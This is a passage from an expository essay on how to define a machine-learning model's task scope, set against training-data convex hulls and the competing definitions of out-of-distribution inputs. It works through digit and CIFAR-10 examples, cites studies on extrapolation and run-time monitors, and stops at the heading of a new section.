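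Suppose a classifier trained on digits written by Census staff misreads a student's 4. If the training set defines the scope, only digits written by staff are in scope, so the 4 is out of scope and the mistake has no bearing on generalisation. The Bureau wanted to read forms filled in by the public, so if the intended use defines the scope, the 4 is in scope and the mistake counts. The second definition is more useful to the Bureau. Under the first, a company could make its model appear to generalise better by collecting a narrower training set.

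The two accounts can also differ in the other direction. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* reports that people can't recognise a non-negligible fraction of the digits in USPS, an older dataset of handwritten digits. If the training set defines the scope, including these illegible digits in it puts them in scope. But a post office might prefer to set such envelopes aside for a clerk, in which case the intended scope covers only legible digits.

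A training set has the advantage of being a definite object, whereas intentions are often vague or unrecorded, but it can fit more than one scope. The staff's digits fit both "handwritten digits" and "digits written by Census staff", just as the giraffe captions fitted both a broad task and a narrow one. Somebody has to choose between these scopes, and that choice depends on the intended use.

It is therefore better to define $\kappa$ by the intended use and to treat the training images as examples, which may represent the scope badly. The lack of students' digits was then a defect in the training set and did not change the scope. The drawback is that a model no longer has a scope of its own, so, as with the two oatmeal kitchens, a claim that it "generalises" is incomplete until someone names the scope.

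### Where the scope ends

The equations for $\Omega^{\kappa}$ and $\Omega^{\neg\kappa}$ assign every image to exactly one of two regions. A computer can find points on the boundary of the hull, but Yousefzadeh and Mollick acknowledge that the exact boundary of the scope may be hard to identify for images, and they treat this as an open research problem. Distance from the training images does not determine which region an image belongs to. Yousefzadeh observes that changing the background of a cat photo or the colour of the cat moves the image a long way in pixel space, though it is still a photo of a cat.

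A deeper difficulty is that for some images there may be no fact about whether they are in-distribution or out-of-distribution. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs by increasing factors and recorded the accuracy of a neural network, ResNet-34, at each step. A factor of 1 leaves the photograph unchanged.

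| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

The accuracy falls at every step, and no step clearly marks where the photographs stop being ordinary inputs. Guérin and colleagues ask whether a dog at the highest brightness, where the picture is badly washed out, is "still a dog". The answer affects the correct label as well as the scope, because "dog" is the wrong label if the picture no longer shows one.

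Philosophers call this problem the sorites paradox, or the paradox of the heap. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains leaves only one. Similarly, a clear photograph of a dog is in scope, and brightening every pixel by one level never seems to put it out of scope, but after at most 255 such steps the image is completely white.

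More information does not always settle such cases. We can know exactly which photograph the washed-out dog came from and how much brighter it is, and still not know whether to count it as in scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea of an absolute borderline case to Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1902 that we can be uncertain whether a word applies "because the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate". More information can often resolve an ambiguous digit, however. Wagstaff shows a ZIP code whose last digit could be a 5 or a 9. The same writer's 9 in the middle of the code looks different, which suggests that the last digit is a 5, and that is its label. The image was in scope all along, and only $t(x)$ was in doubt.

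Guérin and colleagues suggest that a *set* of images could count as out-of-distribution when the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold that the user picks. With a threshold of 70%, for example, the photographs at factors 3 and 4 would be out-of-distribution. This rule gives a clear boundary, but it would make a poor definition of scope. Any set of images that the model handled badly enough would fall outside the scope, so the model could hardly fail to generalise.

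Human eyesight is a better guide, since it doesn't depend on the model under test. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), Hu, Salay and colleagues showed about 2,000 people original and altered photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each one contained a car. They scored each alteration from 0 (no visible loss of quality) to nearly 1 (almost everything lost), and looked for the score at which people's accuracy dropped by a statistically significant amount. For brightness changes to CIFAR-10 photographs, that score was 0.78. Hu and colleagues wanted to specify which changes a vision system should tolerate, but the same score could mark the edge of a scope.

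The edge would still be partly a matter of convention. The figure was 0.89 when Hu and colleagues measured whether people gave the same answer before and after the change, instead of whether they were right. For ImageNet's larger photographs, it was 0.87 by either measure. Giving people longer to look at each picture might well have moved the edge outwards, and testing more participants could have moved it inwards, by making smaller drops in accuracy statistically significant.

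**Graded membership** avoids having to pick a point by giving each input $x$ a degree of membership $\mu(x)$ in $\Omega^{\kappa}$, from 0 to 1. A clear photograph of a dog gets 1, a white square gets 0, and a washed-out dog gets something in between. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* describes how the mathematician Émile Borel, in 1907, replaced the sudden step from "not a heap" to "heap" with a smooth curve of probabilities, and how fuzzy logic later did something similar with degrees of truth. For images, $\mu(x)$ could be the share of people who say they can still recognise something in the image.

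Accuracy then becomes a weighted average in which doubtful inputs count for less:

$$\text{Acc}_{\mu, Q}(f) = \frac{\sum_{x} Q(x)\,\mu(x)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) = t(x)]}{\sum_{x} Q(x)\,\mu(x)}.$$

Here $Q$ covers every input the model might receive. If $\mu$ is always 0 or 1, the formula gives the ordinary accuracy over a sharp scope. For an image with partial membership, $t(x)$ can be the label of the original photograph.

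Suppose the four brightness levels are equally common in use, and their photographs have memberships of 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. (These memberships are invented. Real ones would vary from photograph to photograph, since brightening a dark picture can make it easier to see.) The accuracy of ResNet-34 is then

$$\frac{0.937 + 0.9 \times 0.804 + 0.6 \times 0.552 + 0.3 \times 0.379}{1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3} \approx 75.2\%.$$

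If the scope has a sharp edge, the result depends heavily on where that edge is. The result is 93.7% if only the unchanged photographs are in scope, 87.1% if factor 2 is also included, 76.4% if factor 3 is added, and 66.8% with all four.

Graded membership may not settle the dispute, because people who can't agree whether the washed-out dog is in scope may not agree that it is 0.3 in scope either. *Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) lists degrees as one of several theories of vagueness. Another, supervaluationism, counts a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the vague word precise. For a scope, this means calculating the accuracy for each reasonable edge and reporting the range. If everyone agrees that factor 2 is in scope and factor 4 is out, for example, the accuracy of ResNet-34 is between 76.4% and 87.1%. A rival model that scored 90% with either edge would be better,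 and people could say so without first deciding whether factor 3 is in scope.

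## Is an input outside the training data also outside the scope?

An input outside the training data is usually still within the model's task scope. All 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10 lie outside the convex hull of the 50,000 training photographs, yet each shows one of the ten things, such as a truck or a frog, that a CIFAR-10 classifier is supposed to name. Yousefzadeh measured how far outside the hull they are.

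### Measuring the distance to the hull

The distance from a new image $x$ to the hull comes from a least-squares problem with constraints on the weights:

$$d(x, H) = \min_{\alpha} \Big\| x - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i x_i \Big\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i = 1.$$

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, with each pixel value as a coordinate. The constraints on the weights matter because a CIFAR-10 photograph has only 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so combining 50,000 of them with unrestricted weights could match almost any picture exactly.

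The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. To save time, Yousefzadeh first solves it for part of the training set, then uses the answer as the starting point when adding the next part. Most of the weights are zero in the solution. For one test photograph, the closest point was a blend of only 26 training photographs.

Checking whether an image is in the convex hull of the training data is pointless when images have more pixels than there are training examples. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* explains that the hull then lies in a lower-dimensional subspace, where a new image will almost never fall. For example, the hull of 2,000 scans of 100 by 100 pixels has at most 1,999 dimensions, while the space of possible scans has 10,000.

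For CIFAR-10, Yousefzadeh and Mollick report that test photographs lie outside the hull by between 1% and 27% of its diameter, with an average of 10%. The diameter is the distance between the two training photographs furthest apart, which is 13,621 when pixel values run from 0 to 255. The percentages look small because this is close to the largest distance possible, the $255\sqrt{3072} \approx 14{,}134$ between an all-black picture and an all-white one. Two training photographs are 4,838 apart on average, and a typical test photograph is about 1,360 from the hull, more than a quarter as far.

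Real photographs are still closer to the hull than random images would be. Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixel values in all the images and says that the distances became orders of magnitude larger. The increase can't be that large, because the maximum distance between any two points in the domain is only about ten times 1,360. A smaller increase is plausible, because photographs resemble each other and shuffled images don't.

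Distance from the hull does not mark the edge of the scope either. The average of all 50,000 training photographs, like the grey blur of digits, is in the hull but out of scope. The test photographs furthest from the hull are mostly black or mostly white, and they are in scope even though they lie more than a quarter of the diameter away from it. Any distance cut-off that includes them also includes the meaningless average.

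### Moving test images onto the hull

Yousefzadeh and Mollick also replaced each test photograph with the closest point of the hull and ran a trained network on the results. Its accuracy fell from above 90% on the originals, where it was extrapolating in the previous section's sense, to 33% on the replacements, where it was interpolating. The replacements look vague, and they note that people would struggle to classify most of them without seeing the originals. Moving the photographs from outside the hull onto it therefore arguably took many of them out of scope.

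The result depends on which coordinates describe the images. The last hidden layer of a network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, from which the network computes its class scores. *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) studied a CIFAR-10 network with 64 such features. All the test images were outside the hull in this space too, but moving them onto it did not change the accuracy. Of these images, 78.3% were closer to the hull than to the nearest boundary between two classes.

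In feature space, 78% of the training images blended to form a test image's closest point had the same class as the test image, compared with 27% in pixel space. The closest point to a cat image is therefore mostly a blend of cats in feature space, but in pixel space it is mostly a blend of images of other classes with light and dark patches in similar places.

One test photograph shows a bird between two parallel wires. In feature space, the image was 2.14 from the hull and only 0.37 from the nearest class boundary. When Yousefzadeh erased the wires, the distance to the hull fell to 0.61 and the distance to the boundary rose to 1.23. The photograph is in scope with or without the wires, even though they put it further from the training data.

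### Why new images fall outside

An image is outside the hull if there is any direction in which it is more extreme than every training image. More dimensions mean more directions, and so more ways to be extreme. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, support this with a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a $d$-dimensional ball. In their statement of it, as $d$ grows, the probability that a new point is in the hull of $N$ earlier ones tends to

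$$1 \ \text{ if } N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}, \qquad 0 \ \text{ if } N < \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}.$$

With 100 dimensions, the threshold is about $10^{13}$ points.

This understates the difficulty. The original 1988 theorem is about whether *any* of the $N$ points lies in the hull of the others, which starts to happen when $N$ is near $2^{d/2}$ because the most central points get surrounded first. A new point is much less likely to land in the hull. Its probability of doing so equals the share of the ball that the hull fills, and *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) cites a proof that this share stays near zero until $N$ reaches roughly $d^{d/2}$, which is $10^{100}$ in 100 dimensions. For points drawn from a cube, the threshold is about $2.14^d$, or $10^{33}$ in 100 dimensions. These are limits for large $d$, so the figures are rough, but they strengthen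 the case that ordinary datasets are far too small.

Images are not uniform draws from a ball, and they may vary in only a few ways. Balestriero and colleagues tested whether such data need fewer samples to surround a new point, using points on a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions. The number of samples needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest *flat* space containing the curve. When they confined the data to a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding dimensions around it did not change the number needed.

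They then looked at features from ResNet18, an image network that represents each image as 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and counted the test images inside the hull. For comparison, they did the same with an untrained copy of the network and with random weighted sums of the pixels.

| Dataset | Features used | Random sums | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
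| MNIST | 10 | 83% | 94% | 95% |
| | 20 | 12% | 21% | 52% |
| | 30 | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 10 | 89% | 88% | 92% |
| | 20 | 41% | 23% | 21% |
| | 30 | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 10 | 81% | 91% | 90% |
| | 20 | 48% | 30% | 26% |
| | 30 | 22% | 3% | 1% |

Adding features can move an image out of the hull but never into it, so the share of images inside can't be higher with all 512 features than with 30. Training had no consistent effect on this share. With 30 features, training put more MNIST digits inside the hull, but for ImageNet, 22% of images were inside with the random sums and 1% with the trained network.

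Yousefzadeh and Mollick argue that high dimensionality can't account for the extrapolation, because test images remain well outside the hull even with 64 features and 50,000 training examples. But for 64 dimensions, even the lenient formula, $2^{d/2}/d$, gives 67 million points, far more than 50,000. Test images should therefore be expected to fall outside the hull, and only their distance from it needs further explanation.

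Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argues that even a network's features are the wrong coordinates for testing whether an input is inside the hull of the training data. Suppose two training points lie on a circle, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The point halfway between them along the arc, (0.71, 0.71), is outside their hull in the plane because it is not on the straight line joining them, but it is inside their hull if we measure position along the arc. To find such coordinates, Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress the 128 features of a digit or photo classifier into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then restore them. Four to eight numbers were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy almost unchanged, and nearly all the test images were then inside the hull. With 16 numbers, about half were.

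This answers the claim by Yousefzadeh and Mollick that there is no evidence for a space in which classifiers interpolate, but only weakly. With just ten coordinates, at least 81% of test images fall inside the convex hull of the training images, even when the coordinates are random sums of pixels. Whether a model "interpolates" therefore depends largely on how many numbers we use to describe its inputs.

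### Does the hull predict mistakes?

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether an input is inside or outside the hull does not indicate how well a model generalises. They argue that models in use are almost always extrapolating, and that some of them outperform people. This is hard to dispute for membership alone, because if every test image is outside the hull, membership can't separate the images a model gets right from those it gets wrong.

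Yousefzadeh agrees that the test images are outside the hull but treats their distance and direction from it as informative. An earlier study provides some evidence for this. It described MNIST digits with 100 wavelet features, which summarise patterns at different scales, and built a separate hull for each of the ten digits. The distances to these hulls predicted the right label for more than 98.5% of test images. Distance can therefore help identify the right label, but this result does not show that a network makes more mistakes further from the hull of its whole training set.

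Yousefzadeh and Mollick compare CIFAR-10, where deep networks clearly beat simple models, with credit data that FICO released for a 2018 competition, which a simple model won. Only 54% of the credit test records were outside the hull of the training records, and their average distance from the hull was 1.5% of its diameter. For CIFAR-10, the average was 10%. They suggest that deep networks have an advantage when models must extrapolate far.

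Two datasets are too few to establish this, especially when they differ in so many ways. Each entry in a credit record means something by itself, but a single pixel means almost nothing, and many image networks are built to combine neighbouring pixels. That could explain the image networks' advantage without reference to the hull. A fairer test would compare many datasets, or vary the distance while keeping the kind of data the same.

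They also propose detecting out-of-distribution images by their distance from the hull, because distance from the MNIST hull separates most MNIST test digits from CIFAR-10 photographs. This is an easy case because MNIST digits are white strokes on a black background, so counting black pixels would probably separate most of them from the photographs too. A letter Q written by the same clerks would be a harder test, since it is out of scope but made of the same kind of strokes.

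Bonnasse-Gahot tested more directly whether the hull predicts mistakes, using the 16-number descriptions, where about half the test images were inside the hull. A statistical model used each image's hull membership and its distance from the nearest training image to predict whether the classifier would get it right. Distance mattered much more. Images close to a training example tended to be classified correctly even outside the hull, and isolated images inside it were more likely to be misclassified. The effect of hull membership was inconsistent across networks and datasets. The distance pattern failed for some distance measures in a poorly performing CIFAR-10 network.

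The two sides therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Whether an input lies inside the hull is a poor guide to accuracy, but some distances, measured in some coordinates, do predict mistakes. An image that a model will probably misread can still be in scope, as with the bird between the wires.

### When is extrapolation reliable?

*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) cites the finding that most high-dimensional test points are outside the convex hull of the training data as a reason to design methods for predicting there. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) attributes the difficulty of extrapolation to flexible models, such as neural networks, that make almost no assumptions about how the data arise. Recent theory tries to identify which assumptions would be enough to make extrapolation possible.

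Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, compare the error in a new region $Q$ with the error in the training region $P$. Let $g$ be the difference between the true function and the fitted one, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of differences that are possible. The worst-case ratio of squared errors is

$$\Gamma = \sup_{g} \frac{\text{average of } g^2 \text{ over } Q}{\text{average of } g^2 \text{ over } P},$$

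where $g$ can be any member of $\mathcal{F}$ except zero.

If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every function, $\Gamma$ is infinite, because $g$ can be zero throughout $P$ and as large as we like in $Q$. This is the oatmeal problem with numbers instead of labels. Restricting $\mathcal{F}$ can make $\Gamma$ finite. Suppose $P$ is the interval from 0 to 1 and $Q$ is the interval from 1 to 2. If the only possible errors are multiples of $x$, then $\Gamma = (7/3)/(1/3) = 7$. If they are multiples of $x^5$, then $\Gamma = 2{,}047$.

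Wei and colleagues tried this on five physical systems that change abruptly at a critical point, such as a magnet losing its magnetism as it warms. They trained models on one side of the change and tested them on the other. In the four systems where they could compare the critical point, polynomials and two related methods located it to within 5%, while a standard neural network was off by 11% to 34%. The ratio of errors generally grew as a power of the distance between the training data and the critical point, though for one method it levelled off in some systems.

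In one system, a fluid heated from below, the neural network had the lowest error of all on the temperatures themselves. The true temperatures stopped changing beyond the critical point, and the network's output happened to level off there too. The network was accurate because its output levels off by default, and nothing in its training data could have shown that this would match the true temperatures.

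Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, obtain guarantees for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that a power series describes them exactly around every point. For a function of one variable with training data between $-1$ and $1$, extrapolation as far as $\pm\omega$ can succeed if

$$\omega + \sqrt{\omega^2 - 1} < \rho,$$

where $\rho$ measures how far the function stays smooth when its input can be a complex number. Reaching $\omega = 1.25$, for example, requires $\rho > 2$. With many variables, they prove that the error outside the training region can keep shrinking as the training set grows, even if all the test points are outside.

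These guarantees don't transfer easily to a digit classifier. They apply to holomorphic functions, which are continuous, but the correct label changes abruptly from 1 to 7 somewhere between the two shapes. The neural networks in the proofs are also specially constructed to imitate polynomials, and Adcock and colleagues acknowledge that these networks do no better than the polynomials would.

Both guarantees require someone to specify the new region before calculating anything. Wei and colleagues choose $Q$ because it contains the phase they want to predict, while Adcock and colleagues choose how far to extend each variable. The training data can then help bound the error in that region, but whether anyone needs predictions there depends on what the model is for.

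## What else does “out of distribution” mean?

Yousefzadeh and Mollick call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it falls outside the model's scope. Most researchers use the term differently, to mean that an input comes from a different probability distribution than the training data, that it looks unlike the training examples, or that it belongs to a class the model has no label for. Guérin and colleagues consider the term ambiguous and prefer to sort inputs by whether the model gets them right.

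The table applies all these definitions to five inputs for the digit classifier. The classifier was trained on scans of digits written in pen, and its scope is all handwritten digits. We assume the letter B has corners square enough that nobody would mistake it for an 8.

| Input | Scope | Training distribution | Likeness to training images | Known classes | Model's correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
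| Ordinary digit, read correctly | In | In | In | In | In |
| Digit written in chalk | In | Out | Out | In | In, if read correctly |
| Letter B | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Chest X-ray | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Ordinary digit, misread | In | In | In | In | Out |

The definitions disagree only about the chalk digit and the misread digit, but how these are classified determines what counts as a failure to generalise. If chalk digits are out-of-distribution, misreading them is not a failure, and if every misread digit is out-of-distribution, no misreading can count as one.

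### Data from a different distribution

Literally, "out-of-distribution" (OOD) means that the test data come from a different distribution than the training data, $P_{\text{test}} \neq P_{\text{train}}$. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, call this definition "difference-in-distribution" and criticise it. They warn that people who use "OOD" ambiguously may not realise that their progress on OOD data holds only in limited cases.

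The literal definition of "out of distribution" rules out little. Students wrote about half of the digits in MNIST, so a test set in which they wrote 60% is out-of-distribution for a model trained on MNIST, as is a set of chest X-rays.

The definition also compares whole distributions, so we often can't use it to classify a single image. Suppose the training digits come only from clerks, and students write sevens that look like ones five times as often as clerks do, as in the earlier example. In a pile with equally many sevens from each group, a seven that looks like a one has a 5/6 chance of being a student's, but the image alone may not show which group wrote it.

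Defining an image as out-of-distribution when its probability under the training distribution is low doesn't work for images with many pixels. Suppose a process independently makes each of 10,000 pixels white with probability 0.1 and black otherwise. The most probable image is completely black, because black is the likelier colour at every pixel. But a typical image has about 1,000 white pixels, give or take 30, and the chance of a completely black one is $0.9^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{-458}$. Ranking images by probability would therefore make the black image the most in-distribution of all, although the process will practically never produce it.

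The definition also doesn't limit how the test distribution may differ. The test distribution could even reverse all the labels, so no method can do well on every kind of OOD data. Researchers therefore restrict the changes they consider. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes synthetic datasets that restrict the changes with a causal diagram. A variable for the environment affects the inputs, which have an invariant part and a spurious part. In images of digits, the invariant part might be the shape of the strokes and the spurious part the colour of the paper.

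Farquhar and Gal distinguish four types of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Going by the names, examples for the digit classifier might be rotated scans, house numbers, images of anything except digits, and computer-generated images. They also provide a template for researchers to state which distribution shifts their work considers. Someone who had tested a classifier only on rotated digits would have to say so, instead of claiming that it works on OOD data.

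### Covariate shift and semantic shift

A more common division has two categories. In **covariate shift**, the inputs look different from the training data but still have a right answer under the task, as with the chalk digit. In **semantic shift**, the inputs belong to classes the model has no label for, as with the letter B.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) makes a similar division precise by splitting a description of each input into semantic features $\phi_s$ and background features $\phi_b$. If $y$ is the label, then

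$$p(\phi_b \mid y) = p(\phi_b), \qquad p(\phi_s \mid y) \neq p(\phi_s).$$

The label gives information about the semantic features but not the background ones. For a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative, "beautifully" is a semantic feature, while "movie" and "book" are background features. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is mainly a background shift. A request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system is an example of semantic shift.

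Whether a word is semantic or background depends on the task. If the program had to separate film reviews from book reviews, "movie" would be semantic and "beautifully" would probably be background. The equations contain $y$, so nobody can apply them without first choosing the labels.

Background shift often did little harm in the experiments. A classifier trained on film reviews from the SST-2 dataset correctly classified 93.8% of them and 94.4% of Yelp business reviews. But a detector that scored each review by its probability under a language model could easily tell the two datasets apart. It rated a random Yelp review as more likely to be out of distribution than a random film review 98.7% of the time. Rejecting the Yelp reviews would have discarded mostly correct answers.

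Other background shifts reduced accuracy more. The accuracy of a classifier trained on Yelp reviews fell from 98.2% to 88.9% when it was tested on SST-2. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 90.1% to 67.5% when the sentences came from a new source.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* leaves out "task shift", meaning inputs intended for a different task, on the grounds that users usually know what a model is for. Such inputs, like the X-ray given to a digit classifier, fall most clearly outside a model's scope. Yousefzadeh and Mollick's definition is therefore most useful for cases that the study excludes as too unrealistic to test.

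### When the training set decides

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes for students at the University of Groningen, uses the training set itself to define what is out of distribution. For a classifier of cats and dogs, foxes and houses are out of distribution, and so are cat and dog breeds missing from the training set. The animals' poses, the backgrounds and the lighting can also affect whether an image is in distribution.

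This is a sensible warning about where a model may be unreliable. But if we used it to define what the model should handle, we would excuse every mistake on a missing breed, just as we would excuse mistakes on students' digits if we limited the scope to Census staff's digits.

Valdenegro-Toro also writes that a model cannot make correct predictions outside its training set. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, found otherwise with radar images. They trained 50 copies of a network on 806 simulated images of ten kinds of target, adding heavy random noise to each image during training. For four of the networks, they measured the distance from each new image's features to those of the nearest image in a reference set of noisy simulated images. They flagged the new image as an outlier if this distance exceeded a threshold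 that 99% of the reference images fell within.

| Images | Flagged as outliers | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a higher angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The ranges cover the four networks. All four flagged a larger share of the noise-free simulated images than of the real ones, yet classified the noise-free images more accurately. Rainey and colleagues conclude that data can be "in-task" without being "in-distribution".

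Part of this result is unsurprising, because 806 of the 1,345 noise-free images are the originals of the training images. The flags were still of some use. Among the real images, one network was right about 76% of those it accepted and 52% of those it flagged. Outliers can be harder for a model, but a model won't necessarily do badly on a dataset with a high share of them.

Rainey and colleagues judge whether images are "in-task" by a network's accuracy on them, so the term doesn't mean "in scope", though it sounds similar. They say that whether the images taken from a higher angle are in-task depends on what the end user requires. One network got 81% of these 114 images right and another got 26%, so for a user who needs 75%, the images would be in-task for the first network and out-of-task for the second. Under a definition based on scope, the images are in scope for both networks if people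 want those targets identified, and the second network's 26% is a failure.

### Inputs from unseen classes

Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, argue that OOD detection makes sense only for semantic shift. They want models to cope with other changes in the distribution, such as those caused by cameras and image compression, instead of flagging them.

They object to the usual test of OOD detectors, in which researchers train on one dataset and treat another as out-of-distribution. A detector for CIFAR-10, for example, might have to reject house numbers, scenes or random noise. Simple image statistics are enough to separate these from photographs of objects. Another common choice is TinyImageNet, which shares some of CIFAR-10's classes, including dogs, cats, frogs and birds. A detector is then marked correct for rejecting a photograph of a dog because it came from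 the other dataset, even though dogs are a CIFAR-10 class. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also complain that there is no clear definition of a good OOD dataset, and that the best detectors are already nearly perfect on the standard ones.

Whether a difference is semantic depends on the model's task, even when the photograph and its probability stay the same. Ahmed and Courville give the example of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. This is an anomaly for a model that classifies scenes, but not for one that recognises objects, since the bed is still a bed. They argue that wanting the second model to be less sure of the bed because it is in a kitchen amounts to preferring a biased model.

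They recommend holding out one class at a time. With CIFAR-10, this means training ten classifiers, each on nine of the classes, and testing whether each one flags images of the class left out. All the images come from the same dataset, so a detector gets much less help from quirks in how they were collected. They also propose a harder version that uses groups of similar classes from ImageNet, such as six kinds of spider. This is closer to the problem a naturalists' app faces, since it should ask for expert help with an unfamiliar species instead of labelling it as a known one.

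*Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) replies that any type of distribution shift can affect performance and safety, and that detectors built only for new classes may be unreliable on other shifts. Rainey and colleagues add that people are still trying to make classifiers robust to covariate shift, which suggests that the robust classifiers Ahmed and Courville want don't yet exist.

These replies are about what models can do now, while Ahmed and Courville describe what models should do, so both can be right. If the digit classifier misreads a fifth of chalk digits, a warning on every chalk digit could be useful. But the misread digits are still failures to generalise, because the classifier was supposed to read them.

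The boundary of semantic shift is unclear. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) finds that benchmarks use inconsistent and subjective criteria to decide which images are out-of-distribution. Some inputs also fall between two known classes. Ahmed and Courville suggest that a model trained on lions and tigers should assign each class a 50% probability for a liger, the offspring of a lion and a tigress.

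The columns for scope and known classes are identical in the table of five inputs, but the two definitions differ when a model's list of classes doesn't match its task. Suppose somebody trains a classifier on MNIST without the 9s, and it can output only the digits 0 to 8. Every 9 belongs to an unseen class. But if a post office wants the classifier to read ZIP codes, 9s are in scope, and if one digit in ten is a 9, its accuracy can't exceed 90%. Counting the 9s as out-of-distribution would hide the model's most serious fault. The definitions also differ on a typed 7, which belongs to a known class but is out of scope because it isn't handwritten.

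### Inputs the model gets wrong

Recent work has moved from detecting new classes towards detecting failures, including failures on familiar classes, according to Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*. Guérin and colleagues take this approach to run-time monitors, which are programs that check the inputs to a working model and reject those it seems likely to get wrong. They define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs on which it is correct. In the notation used so far,

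$$D_f = \{\, x \in \Omega : f(x) = t(x) \,\}.$$

Inputs with no right answer among the model's classes, such as the X-ray, are outside $D_f$. We call $D_f$ the model's **correct set** and keep "scope" for what the task covers. The correct set is specific to one model, so retraining the network will usually change it.

An ideal OOD detector can disagree with an ideal monitor by rejecting a chalk digit that the model would have read correctly, or by accepting an ordinary digit that the model misreads. Even training images can be outside the correct set. The ResNet-34 network in the brightness experiment misclassified 127 of the 50,000 photographs it was trained on.

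Guérin and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating a *perfect* OOD detector, which was easy because they knew which dataset each image came from. They began with three ordinary datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers). They paired each one with nine OOD sets:

- three sets of images from unseen classes
- three sets of altered test images, which they had brightened, blurred or pixelated
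- three sets of adversarial images, with small changes designed to make the network fail

This gave 27 OOD datasets, and they tested each with two networks. They then measured recall, the share of the network's errors that the perfect detector would reject. For unseen classes, the median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of those experiments the detector would let through more than 7% of the errors. Recall was lower still for the altered and adversarial images.

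A little arithmetic explains the result for unseen classes. Suppose there are $n_{\text{in}}$ ordinary images, on which the model has an error rate of $e$, and $n_{\text{out}}$ images from unseen classes, on which it is always wrong. The detector rejects all of the second group and none of the first, so

$$\text{recall} = \frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{out}} + e\, n_{\text{in}}}.$$

With equal numbers of ordinary images and images from unseen classes, and an error rate of 7.5% on the ordinary ones, a perfect OOD detector flags the model's errors with a recall of 0.93. If unseen classes are rare, recall can be much lower. With one unseen-class image for every 100 ordinary ones and an error rate of only 1% on the ordinary ones, half of the errors are on ordinary images, and the detector misses all of that half.

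When images are altered, an OOD detector also rejects some that the model would classify correctly. ResNet-34 misclassified 6.3% of the original CIFAR-10 photographs and 44.8% of those brightened by a factor of 3. In an equal mixture of the two, a perfect OOD detector would reject every brightened photograph. This would catch 88% of the errors, but ResNet-34 would have classified 55% of the rejected photographs correctly.

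Real monitors also compared differently under the two standards. Of the six monitors Guérin and colleagues tested, Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of the networks' errors, but it had no clear lead at catching OOD images. They recommend evaluating monitors by the errors they catch, which anyone with labelled test images can measure.

The correct set suits this purpose because a monitor protects one particular model, and its users want to stop a wrong answer whatever kind of input caused it. It can't define generalisation, which Guérin and colleagues don't suggest it should. If we count only the inputs in $D_f$, then

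$$\frac{\sum_{x \in D_f} Q(x)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) = t(x)]}{\sum_{x \in D_f} Q(x)} = 1$$

for any model that is ever right, because $D_f$ contains only inputs on which $f(x) = t(x)$. A classifier that outputs 0 for everything would have an accuracy of 100%, since its correct set consists of images of zeros. A much better classifier would have a larger correct set and the same accuracy.

The correct set becomes informative when we compare it with a scope that somebody chose without looking at the model's mistakes. The accuracy from earlier, with weighting $Q$, is the share of the scope that lies in the correct set:

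$$\text{Acc}_{\kappa, Q}(f) = \sum_{x \in \Omega^{\kappa} \cap D_f} Q(x).$$

If the ten digits are equally common, the classifier that always outputs 0 scores 10%. The chalk digits it misclassifies lower its score because they are still in $\Omega^{\kappa}$, even though they are not in $D_f$.

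## Can a program detect inputs that are out of scope?

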